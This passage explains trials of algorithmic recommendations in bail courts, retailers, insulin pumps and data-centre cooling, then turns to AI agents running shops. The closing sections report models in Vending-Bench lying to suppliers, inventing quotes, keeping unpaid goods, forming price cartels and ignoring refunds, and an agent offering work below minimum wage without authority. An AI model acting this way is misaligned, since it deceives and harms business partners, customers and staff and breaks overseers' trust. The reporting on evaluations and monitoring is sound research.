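| Diversion from jail | 57% | 27% |
| Immigration detention before June 2017 | well over half | almost none |

When the software recommended detention, judges in the mid-Atlantic city released the person more than half the time, while immigration officers rarely did. This suggests that fear of blame is not the main influence everywhere. Hausman suggests that officers may have followed the software because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. How much a recommendation protects decision-makers from blame, or exposes them to it, probably depends on who can punish them for ignoring it.

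### Whether judges improve on the algorithm

Recommendations can change decisions without improving them. Albright's study doesn't cover missed court dates or new arrests, and people ICE kept in detention had no chance to show whether they would have attended their hearings.

Megan Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky law before Albright did, reported in 2018 that it led to only a small increase in the number of people released before trial. A lenient decision doesn't add to that number if the defendant would have paid bail anyway. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose. The law's effect faded over the following years as judges went back to their old habits. Albright's 50% wouldn't show this because it is an average over the two years after the law. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state.

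Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges who depart from an algorithm's recommendations make better or worse decisions than the algorithm would have. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between 2016 and 2020. Judges saw a recommendation to release or detain, along with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. By law, the judges could consider only these two risks, which the researchers group together as misconduct.

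A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge is no worse at judging which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group's misconduct with the misconduct that would have occurred if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to whichever judge was on shift, so all the judges saw roughly the same mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the line to 100% to estimate how all the defendants below that score would have behaved if released.

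In the study, judges' decisions led on average to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. The overall misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points either way.

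These results depend on the extended line being right, though other ways of drawing it gave similar answers. The judges in the comparison had already seen the algorithm's advice, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm might still have done better than they would have without the advice.

### What the better judges did differently

The successful minority overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and did not differ significantly from them in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. The one clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the successful group.

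Some judges who look best on noisy estimates may only have been lucky, a problem known as the winner's curse. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge predicted from the first half to do one point worse than another did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so much of the difference seems to last.

To look for reasons, they divided the judges into a group that probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a reasonable chance of doing better. Both groups treated the facts that went into the risk score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker group was more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. It was more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, although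 that charge did predict misconduct.

In a survey, the weaker judges also said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when they decided whether to require bail.

The stronger judges were also about 9 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release, and about 13 points more likely to order supervision. Angelova and colleagues treat this mainly as a sign that these judges are better at recognising which defendants need which conditions. But treatment and supervision might reduce misconduct directly, in which case some of these judges' advantage comes from the conditions they ordered rather than from more accurate predictions.

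After handling a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed, though the difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant. Angelova and colleagues regard the reaction as a response to irrelevant news. Albright points out that it could also reflect fear of blame, because the public watches lenient judges more closely after a recent violent crime.

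After such a case, release rates for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points. Over the whole period, about a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, although they did not close the gap. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues reported that the less accurate judges widened it. Accuracy and racial fairness therefore did not conflict, at least in this city.

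If the study is right, a ban on overrides would prevent more bad decisions than good ones, but it would also stop some judges from improving on the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, which makes it hard to limit overrides to them.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can show whether judges do better with an algorithm than without it. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners, who decide on release at a defendant's first appearance, saw the assessment in half of the cases. They did not have to follow it.

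Randomisation also helps with outcomes that nobody can observe. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 defendants. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would behave well if released without cash bail, though nobody knows that number. If 600 defendants are released without cash bail and behave well in the half without the assessment, and 620 in the half with it, the unknown number cancels out when the halves are compared, and the assessment has spared about 20 people an unnecessary demand for cash.

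Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. An earlier analysis led by Kosuke Imai, using preliminary data from the trial, had found that the assessment had little effect on decisions overall or on racial differences in them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that replacing the human with either the risk assessment or a language model would have made decisions less accurate. This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges. But the places, tools and tests were different. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also depended on the algorithm's own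 cut-offs, and a tool that ranks people well can still make many mistakes if its cut-off is too strict or too lenient.

The Dane County result is more typical than Kentucky's. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's recommendation may have been unusually influential because it came from the legislature and judges had to give a reason for rejecting it.

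The trial may also have understated the assessment's effect, because the same commissioners handled cases with and without it. A commissioner who has read hundreds of assessments knows roughly what raises the score and may apply the same criteria when the assessment is missing. In the tissue-sample experiments, people repeated an AI's errors when they later worked alone. If commissioners carried over the assessment's criteria in the same way, decisions in the two halves of the trial would differ less than decisions made before and after a court adopts the tool.

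## Trials in companies: gains, overrides and targeting

Experiments are easier to run in companies than in courts. A shop can judge the results by its revenue or profit, while no single figure shows whether a court's bail decisions were good. A shop can also follow a recommendation for some products and ignore it for others, although some companies are unwilling to assign products at random.

### Higher prices at Rue La La

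Rue La La is an online shop that sells fashion at deep discounts in "events" that last a few days. Many styles in an event are new to the shop and have no sales history. Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi (2015), in *Analytics for an Online Retailer*, describe a system that forecasts how well each new style would sell at various prices, then chooses the combination of prices for competing styles that should bring in the most revenue. The system could recommend only a higher price or no change. To protect the shop's reputation for bargains, they limited increases to 15 dollars or 15%, whichever was larger.

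Managers feared that higher prices would put customers off and leave the shop with unsold stock. Showing different prices to different customers would have been the cleanest test, but the company expected complaints. Instead, between January and May 2014, Ferreira and colleagues took about 6,000 styles for which the system recommended a higher price, raised the price of roughly half and left the rest unchanged. They kept competing styles in the same group, because making one dress more expensive can push shoppers towards a similar one. As new events came along, they chose the groups to have similar prices, discounts and expected sales, rather than assigning styles at random.

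| Price group | Estimated change in revenue | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | −3.4% | −11.5% to 7.7% |
| Second | 11.4% | 3.9% to 19.2% |
| Third | 12.5% | 1.1% to 23.4% |
| Fourth | 13.7% | 3.4% to 22.8% |
| Most expensive | 23.8% | 5.4% to 47.6% |
| All styles | 9.7% | 2.3% to 17.8% |

Higher prices clearly reduced sales only in the cheapest group, where 15 dollars is a large increase. The company has since limited increases to 5 dollars for styles that cost less than 50 dollars. Sales in the other groups may have held up partly because the shop often has very few of an item. If one dress is left in a certain size, and ten people would buy it at 100 dollars but only two at 110, the shop sells it either way and earns 10 dollars more at the higher price.

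The overall gain is less certain than it looks in the table, because a 95% interval would reach down to zero. In the two cheapest groups, the styles with raised prices also tended to start at lower prices, which may have made the results look better than they were.

It is harder to tell whether the gain came from the optimisation or just from raising prices. Ferreira and colleagues asked the company what it would have done with the forecasts alone, and it said it would have raised prices on styles likely to sell out. They estimate that this would have captured about 30% of the gain, but describe the figure as back-of-the-envelope. A better estimate would need a third group of styles, priced by merchants who had seen the forecasts but no recommendations.

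The design also couldn't detect a gradual loss of customers' trust. The same customers browsed both halves of the experiment, so anyone who decided that Rue La La was no longer a bargain would have bought less from both.

### Stock orders at JD.com

JD.com, China's largest retailer by revenue, already used software that forecast demand and delivery times, then calculated stock orders from the two forecasts. In spring 2020, the company compared this two-step method with a neural network that calculated orders directly from the data. Researchers had trained the network on the orders that would have been best in hindsight.

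The trial began on 30 March, lasted about a month and covered tea sets, baking supplies, seasonings and other dry foods in 12 distribution centres. The network ordered stock for 6,097 combinations of a product and a centre. The researchers matched these with as many others that had similar demand and delivery times but stayed on the old system.

They judged both systems by total cost, counting 12 for each unit held in stock and 88 for each unit that customers wanted but couldn't get, so a missing unit counted about seven times as much as one held in stock.

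| | Month before | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, new system | 1,569 | 1,095 |
| Average cost, old system | 1,674 | 1,837 |
| Days out of stock, new system | 24% | 17% |
| Days out of stock, old system | 22% | 26% |

If costs under the new system had followed the old system's trend, they would have risen to about 1,732. Actual costs were 37% lower.

That is a very large gain over software that was already in use, and there are reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. JD.com's marketing and retail staff volunteered the products for the new system. Matching corrects for differences in demand and delivery times, but not for the staff's other reasons for choosing those products, which may have included watching them closely. China's economy was also recovering from its first lockdowns, and a system that copes best with a sudden rise in demand might have a smaller advantage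 in an ordinary month.

The result also says little about whether software orders better than people do, because both groups relied on software.

### Merchants who change the forecast

Staff don't always follow a system's recommendations. After a year, experts at one consumer electronics company were still overriding a stock system more than 80% of the time.

Two trials at retailers of vehicle and other spare parts seem to give conflicting results on whether such overrides help. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report that merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that letting merchants intervene raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

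One likely explanation is that the merchants changed different things in the two trials. In the later trial they adjusted the demand forecast, and the algorithm calculated the stock from the adjusted figure. Suppose the buyer at the sushi shop hears that three coaches are due tomorrow and raises the forecast from 100 trays to 130. At a unit cost of 2, the formula then gives an order of 147. A buyer who overrides the order directly has to redo that calculation in their head, and might well order 130, which would repeat the mistake of ordering the mean. Changing the forecast lets the buyer add a missing fact without weighing the costs again. The trials may also have differed in other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

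Both trials found that human judgment helped with new products. In the earlier trial, overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature and declining ones. In the later one, merchants cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 5.98 to 2.35 for growing products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. A new product has little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, while a merchant may have talked to the supplier about it.

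But only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later trial were in the growth stage, and merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of the established products. Most of their changes were therefore to products whose forecasts, on average, they did not improve.

A web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues explains why even a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

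var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)

The adjustment adds its own variance, so it helps only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's error to remove more variance than it adds. If the forecast for the sushi shop is 10 trays too low and the buyer adds 15, the new forecast is better because it is only 5 too high. If the buyer adds 25, the forecast is 15 too high, which is worse than before even though the buyer was right to raise it. In the trial, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, so overall the merchants did know something useful.

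The merchants knew most about the products that earned the most, or tried hardest with them. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by their earnings in the previous year and divided them into tenths. The top tenth had earned 62% of the total margin and accounted for about two-thirds of the gain from letting merchants intervene. The merchants' adjustments slightly reduced profits in three of the lower tenths.

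By the same calculation, merchants would have achieved 107% of the gain by adjusting only the top 30% of forecasts. The extra 7% may only reflect the winner's curse, but even without it, merchants could leave the other 70% unadjusted and lose little or none of the gain.

### Predicting which overrides will pay

Zalando, a large European fashion retailer, has tested a more selective approach. Every week, an algorithm sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, aiming to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each handle part of the range, can override the algorithm with a deeper discount. They know about fashion trends that the data don't yet show, but they manage so many products that they set the same discount in every country. At the time of the study, their overrides affected 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

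*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised trials in which the company blocked some of these overrides. The managers in the first trial didn't know about it, so they had no reason to behave differently.

The first trial lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the company tested only the half of overrides that its software rated worse, based on the expected profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the software's price. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and reduced revenue by 60%, but profit increased by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because profit with the overrides would have been small, since losses on half of these products would have partly cancelled out profits on the other half.

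The second trial gave less support for banning overrides than the first. It covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override for 13 days, including those the software expected to do well. Among products with blocked overrides, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant effect on profit. Huelden and colleagues then divided the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, as in the first trial, but this time the difference could have been due to chance.

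Zalando could therefore earn more by letting promising overrides through and blocking the rest. Huelden and colleagues explain why software can screen overrides even though it is part of the system that the manager disagrees with. The pricing algorithm works under safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which stop it from acting on a doubtful forecast. When a manager asks for a deep discount and the forecast also supports one, exceeding the limit is probably safe because the two sources agree. But the filter may reject an override from a manager who has spotted a trend that the forecast misses entirely.

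Neither trial lasted long enough to follow a whole fashion season. Blocking the overrides in the first trial cut the number of items sold by 65%, which left far more clothes in the warehouse. If the company later had to clear them at even deeper discounts, the profit measured over 15 days would overstate the gain. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

### Knowledge, habit and effort

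Zalando's managers had information that the algorithm lacked. At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, managers seem to have rejected recommendations largely because they were used to a different way of setting prices.

Zara cuts prices every week or so during its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended these cuts raised revenue by almost 6%, but when the company introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the managers' decisions over seven clearance sales.

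Before they had the software, managers watched how quickly the stock was running out, which is a poor guide to revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At 40 euros it would sell 70 of them and take 2,800 euros, and at 25 euros it would sell all 100 and take 2,500. A manager who wants to sell every coat will choose 25 euros, and Zara's rules don't allow a price to go up again during the sale.

The data fit this explanation. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would take to run out was associated with a 2.3% rise in the chance that a manager would reject the recommendation, and with a larger departure from it when they did. Workload mattered too, as each additional price to set was associated with a 6.8% rise in the chance of a rejection. Managers of franchised stores, if anything, followed the software more when they had more prices to set. A heavier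 workload can therefore lead people to follow a recommendation or to reject it.

Zara left the decision to its managers but changed their screens. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. After both changes, franchise managers followed 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, from a starting level of 46.4%. In the sepsis experiment, explanations made no difference to how closely doctors followed advice, but they listed the data behind the recommendation, while Zara's screens showed managers what a price would achieve. Zara did not assign the new screens at random, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared groups of managers over time, and something else may have contributed to the change.

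Some overrides save effort. At warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to put the items in. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021), by Sun and colleagues, reports that packers depart from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slows packing on average.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For instance, a packer might see that a winter coat will squash down. In a "complexity deviation", the instructions are too awkward to carry out. A plan that fills a box to the last centimetre may take several attempts, so the packer uses a larger box.

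Sun and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to account for these deviations, then randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. Among the packages that the researchers expected to cause trouble, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new version, compared with 29.5% with the old, and packing took 4.5% less time. The old algorithm was designed to fill each box, without accounting for what packers would do with its instructions. Overrides can therefore reveal a drawback that the designers left out of the objective. To judge whether the new version is better overall, the company would also need to measure how much cardboard and van space it uses.

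A model can also outperform people when it is based on their own past decisions. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation that includes a randomised trial, used a model of salespeople's past pricing to recommend prices for new orders. In most cases the model's prices earned more, which the dissertation attributes partly to consistency. The model always gives the same price for the same order, while a tired or hurried salesperson may not. The salespeople still did better with unusual products and unfamiliar clients, much as the spare-parts merchants did better with new products.

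Managers can also habitually override the timing of recommendations. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. Comparing only monthly totals might not reveal these overrides.

Because habits take time to form and change, a trial's length can determine its result. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set their own prices. The managers hardly used this freedom for two months, then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. A trial as short as Zalando's would have found no effect from letting managers set prices.

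### Four customers and one telephone

The trials so far concern what to charge, stock or pack, but many companies also have to decide whom to contact. A telephone company that calls the customers most likely to leave may miss the ones a call could persuade to stay.

Consider four invented customers:

| Customer | Situation | Chance of leaving without a call | Chance of leaving with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
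| Ana | Is moving abroad | 90% | 90% |
| Ben | Has forgotten that he still pays | 60% | 75% |
| Chloe | Finds the service too expensive | 40% | 15% |
| Dev | Is happy | 5% | 5% |

Shteingart and colleagues would call Ana a "lost cause", Ben a "sleeping dog", Chloe a "persuadable" and Dev a "sure thing". If the company calls nobody, it loses 1.95 of the four on average. If it has time for two calls and chooses the people at highest risk, it calls Ana and Ben, and its average loss rises to 2.10. If it calls only Chloe, the average loss falls to 1.70.

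A simple experiment could fail to reveal this. Suppose the company has thousands of customers like these, and it calls everyone in one group and no one in another. On average, it would lose 1.85 of every four customers in the first group and 1.95 in the second. The company would conclude that calls help a little and might then call everyone, when calling only the Chloes would save two and a half times as many customers.

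Shteingart and colleagues cite research in which choosing people by the effect an action would have on them was at best three times as effective as choosing them by risk.

The last column of the table is hard to fill in because the company never sees both outcomes for the same customer. It can estimate risk from the records of everyone who has ever left, but to fill in this column it has to call some customers at random and compare them with similar customers it didn't call.

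### Reminders about financial aid

A trial with college students shows that this difficulty matters in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), by Athey, Keleher and Spiess, describes an experiment with more than 53,000 students who had to renew their financial aid applications. Some were reminded to do so before an early deadline. In one year of the experiment, 37% of students would have filed early without a reminder, and reminding everyone raised this by 6.4 percentage points.

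Reminders were most effective for students with a middling chance of filing early. If colleges could remind only half of the students, choosing those least likely to file would be detrimental, although it seems an obvious choice. The trial doesn't show why, but students with a very low chance may have had other reasons not to apply, such as plans to leave college, and those with a very high chance hardly needed a reminder.

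This fits the lesson of the four customers, but risk may still be useful for targeting, because estimates of a reminder's effect are noisy. Suppose a researcher estimates the effect for one narrow group by comparing 100 students who received a reminder with 100 who didn't. If about 37% of them file early, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which is larger than the average effect of a reminder. A rule that ignores risk and picks the groups with the highest estimated effects is therefore prone to the winner's curse.

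Athey, Keleher and Spiess therefore combined the two approaches. Predictions of who will file without a reminder are fairly accurate, but they don't measure how much a reminder would help. Estimates of that effect are less accurate. A combined rule can sort students by their predicted likelihood of filing, then use the experiment to find which part of that range responds best to reminders. They estimate that reminding half of the students under their preferred rule would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. That is about 48 additional early filers per 1,000 students, compared with 64 from reminding everyone and 32 from reminding a random half.

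If a reminder is an automated message that costs almost nothing, colleges should probably skip the rule, send the reminder to everyone and gain the other 16 early filers. Targeting matters more when each contact takes up somebody's time, as with the health workers who telephone mothers in India.

The ideal range may also vary between programmes. A strong offer could win over customers who have nearly decided to leave, while a gentle reminder may work only on people who already meant to act. A company that copied the rule for middling students without its own experiment would be assuming that its customers respond to an offer as these students responded to a reminder.

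Early filing is also only a proxy for what colleges and students want. Students who missed the deadline could still apply, so some of the additional early filers would probably have applied a few weeks later anyway. If so, the reminders led those students to apply sooner but did not give them aid they would otherwise have lost.

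## Systems that act without case-by-case review

The merchants and packers in these trials could change the actions the software recommended. Other systems act before anyone reviews the action, often because there are too many actions to review. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day, too often for a person to approve each dose and still sleep. People still decide what such a system may do, when it must stop and who checks it afterwards. These arrangements work much better for insulin pumps and data-centre cooling than they have so far for language models that run small businesses.

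### Insulin every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. A severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can be fatal. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may lose consciousness.

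Control-IQ, made by Tandem, is a widely used system that adjusts insulin doses automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. The program uses recent readings and the insulin already delivered to forecast glucose half an hour ahead. If the forecast is too high, the pump increases the background flow of insulin, and if it is too low, the pump reduces or suspends the flow. The system can also give a larger correction dose, but at most once an hour. If the readings stop, the pump returns to the background rate the user programmed.

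*Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a review of devices in use in Europe in early 2023, reports that the limits change during sleep and exercise. During sleep, the pump aims for 112.5 to 120 milligrams per decilitre and gives no correction doses. During exercise, which can make glucose drop quickly, it aims for 140 to 160 and suspends background insulin if it forecasts glucose below 80. In this design, which engineers call a hybrid closed loop, users still have to tell the pump when they eat, so a person remains involved in some of the largest doses of the day.

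*New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises the main trial of Control-IQ, which followed 168 people aged 14 or over for six months. Researchers randomly assigned them to the automated system or to a pump and sensor without it. In the automated group, time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, or by about 2.4 hours a day, while in the other group it stayed at 59%. Time with low glucose also fell with the automated system. Sue Brown and colleagues published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They reported no severe hypoglycaemia in either group and one case of ketoacidosis, in the automated group, after the part that carries insulin into the body failed, a fault the program can't overcome by ordering more insulin.

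Later studies found a benefit of similar size. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 analysis that pools seven randomised trials, found a gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points (95% interval 9.54 to 13.97). It found no significant reduction in low glucose during the day, so most of the gain came from less time with high glucose. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* found a gain of more than 10 points among over 9,000 users, which lasted all year. This second study included only people who used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it can't show how well it worked for people who stopped using it.

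*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a trial of a dosing program that researchers had deliberately made less aggressive than an earlier version. In 36 adults who spent 12 days on each treatment, the automated system raised time in the target glucose range from 61% with the sensor-augmented pump to 69%, and cut time with low glucose from 3.5% to 1.6%. The automated system was working 90.2% of the time, so a fallback had to set the dose for more than two hours a day.

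Insulin delivery can be fully automated for some patients. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* tested this in people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Among the 26 people in the main analysis, glucose was in a narrower target range 52.8% of the time with the automated system and 37.7% with standard treatment. Low glucose was rare with both.

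### Cooling at Google

In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI subsidiary, built a system that recommended settings for the equipment that cools Google's data centres. Operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind claimed that the system cut the cooling bill by 40%.

The operators helped prompt the move to direct control. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018, the software was managing the cooling at several data centres by itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

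Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards any action whose benefit is too uncertain, then picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. It then checks that choice against a list of limits that the operators wrote.

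The instructions go from Google's cloud computers to the control system in the building, which checks them again against its own limits. This second check doesn't rely on the neural networks, so a bad prediction can't disable it. If the system breaks a safety constraint anyway, it switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time. Control then returns gradually to the ordinary rules used before, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

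Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. They attribute the further drop to the growing amount of data. These are the company's own figures, and they compare energy use with past performance rather than with similar data centres that stayed on the old rules, so weather or other changes may explain part of the improvement.

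The earlier figure of 40% doesn't show that the operators did better than the software. The two figures may come from different sites and measures, and Google gave the software a narrower range of settings once nobody was approving its actions. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings for safety, but don't say how much.

### A language model with a shop

A language model that runs a business has a wider range of actions than a cooling system that can only change the settings of known equipment, because it can write to anyone about anything. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked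 the model into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the model for the job.

Newer models and better tools made the shop more successful, and by December it rarely ended a week at a loss. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says one of the most useful changes was making the model look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The model had no access to a payment interface, so a person still checked every purchase.

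Anthropic had less success when it added a second model as chief executive to improve the shopkeeper's performance and curb its discounts and giveaways. The shopkeeper needed this model's approval for financial decisions. The second model rejected over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes this to both roles using the same underlying model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. A second model trained on similar refugee records would likewise have repeated the first one's errors.

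Both models were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a job guarding against theft for $10 an hour, although that is below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. People noticed both errors by chance. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, they persuaded it to give away its entire stock, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

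In a later, larger trial, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and the job of hiring staff. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months about $60,000 was left and revenue had reached about $20,000. The agent was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Andon Labs had also stepped in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour rules.

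The shop has an automated monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff to violations, but it did not prevent a slow failure. The agent wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took no action for months while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) recounts how Andon Labs finally prompted the agent to look for its own policies. The agent then recommended dismissal, which staff reviewed and carried out. A monitor that checks for forbidden actions may easily miss a failure to act.

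### Profit in a simulated year

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, and its score depends only on its final bank balance. In a variant called Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

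Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from 24 September. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Small differences mean little, because each model had only a handful of runs and Opus 5's average is uncertain by about $2,100. All five averages are far below the roughly $63,000 that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates for a strong human strategy.

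Some of the money came from conduct that a real business could not defend. The three models new in September all deceived suppliers, though they did not fix prices with each other. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misstated terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

Opus 5 had gone further in July, inventing rival quotes to push suppliers' prices down and breaking 11 truces with competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Over six Arena runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, and in one run it wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund requests saved money and carried no clear penalty. In the same competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others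 had agreed (Reece, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol still won after paying $655 in refunds, so a high score did not require cheating customers.

The simulation lacked most of the limits a company would want. The models had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, and the score didn't penalise false statements or unpaid refunds. The models could email management about problems, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. The objective was therefore wrong in much the same way as a liver score that leaves out some years of life. Andon Labs designed the test to see what models do under such conditions, so the results don't show how often they would deceive suppliers under stricter instructions.

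Good conduct in one model does not guarantee good conduct in the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, less price fixing than before, and lower earnings. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a newer Claude model had again lied to a supplier and formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation. A company would need to repeat its safety tests each time it updates the model behind its agent.

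In September 2026, Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that lets outsiders use AI agents to run real companies. The agents have access to email, telephones and bank accounts. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports that Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and that Andon Labs calls automated monitoring its top priority.

### Why some systems are easier to leave alone

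| | Insulin pump | Data-centre cooling | Business agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Doses of one drug | Settings of known equipment | Prices, orders, promises, contracts, hiring |
| When errors show | Within minutes or hours | Within minutes | After days or months, or never |
| Measure of success | Time in target range | Energy use and temperature | Profit, which leaves out honesty and legality |
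| Can harm be undone? | Often, if the user notices low glucose and eats sugar in time | Usually, if temperatures return to normal in time | Money can often be repaid, but a dismissal or a lost supplier is harder to undo |
| Safe default | Preset background rate | The building's ordinary rules | No obvious one |

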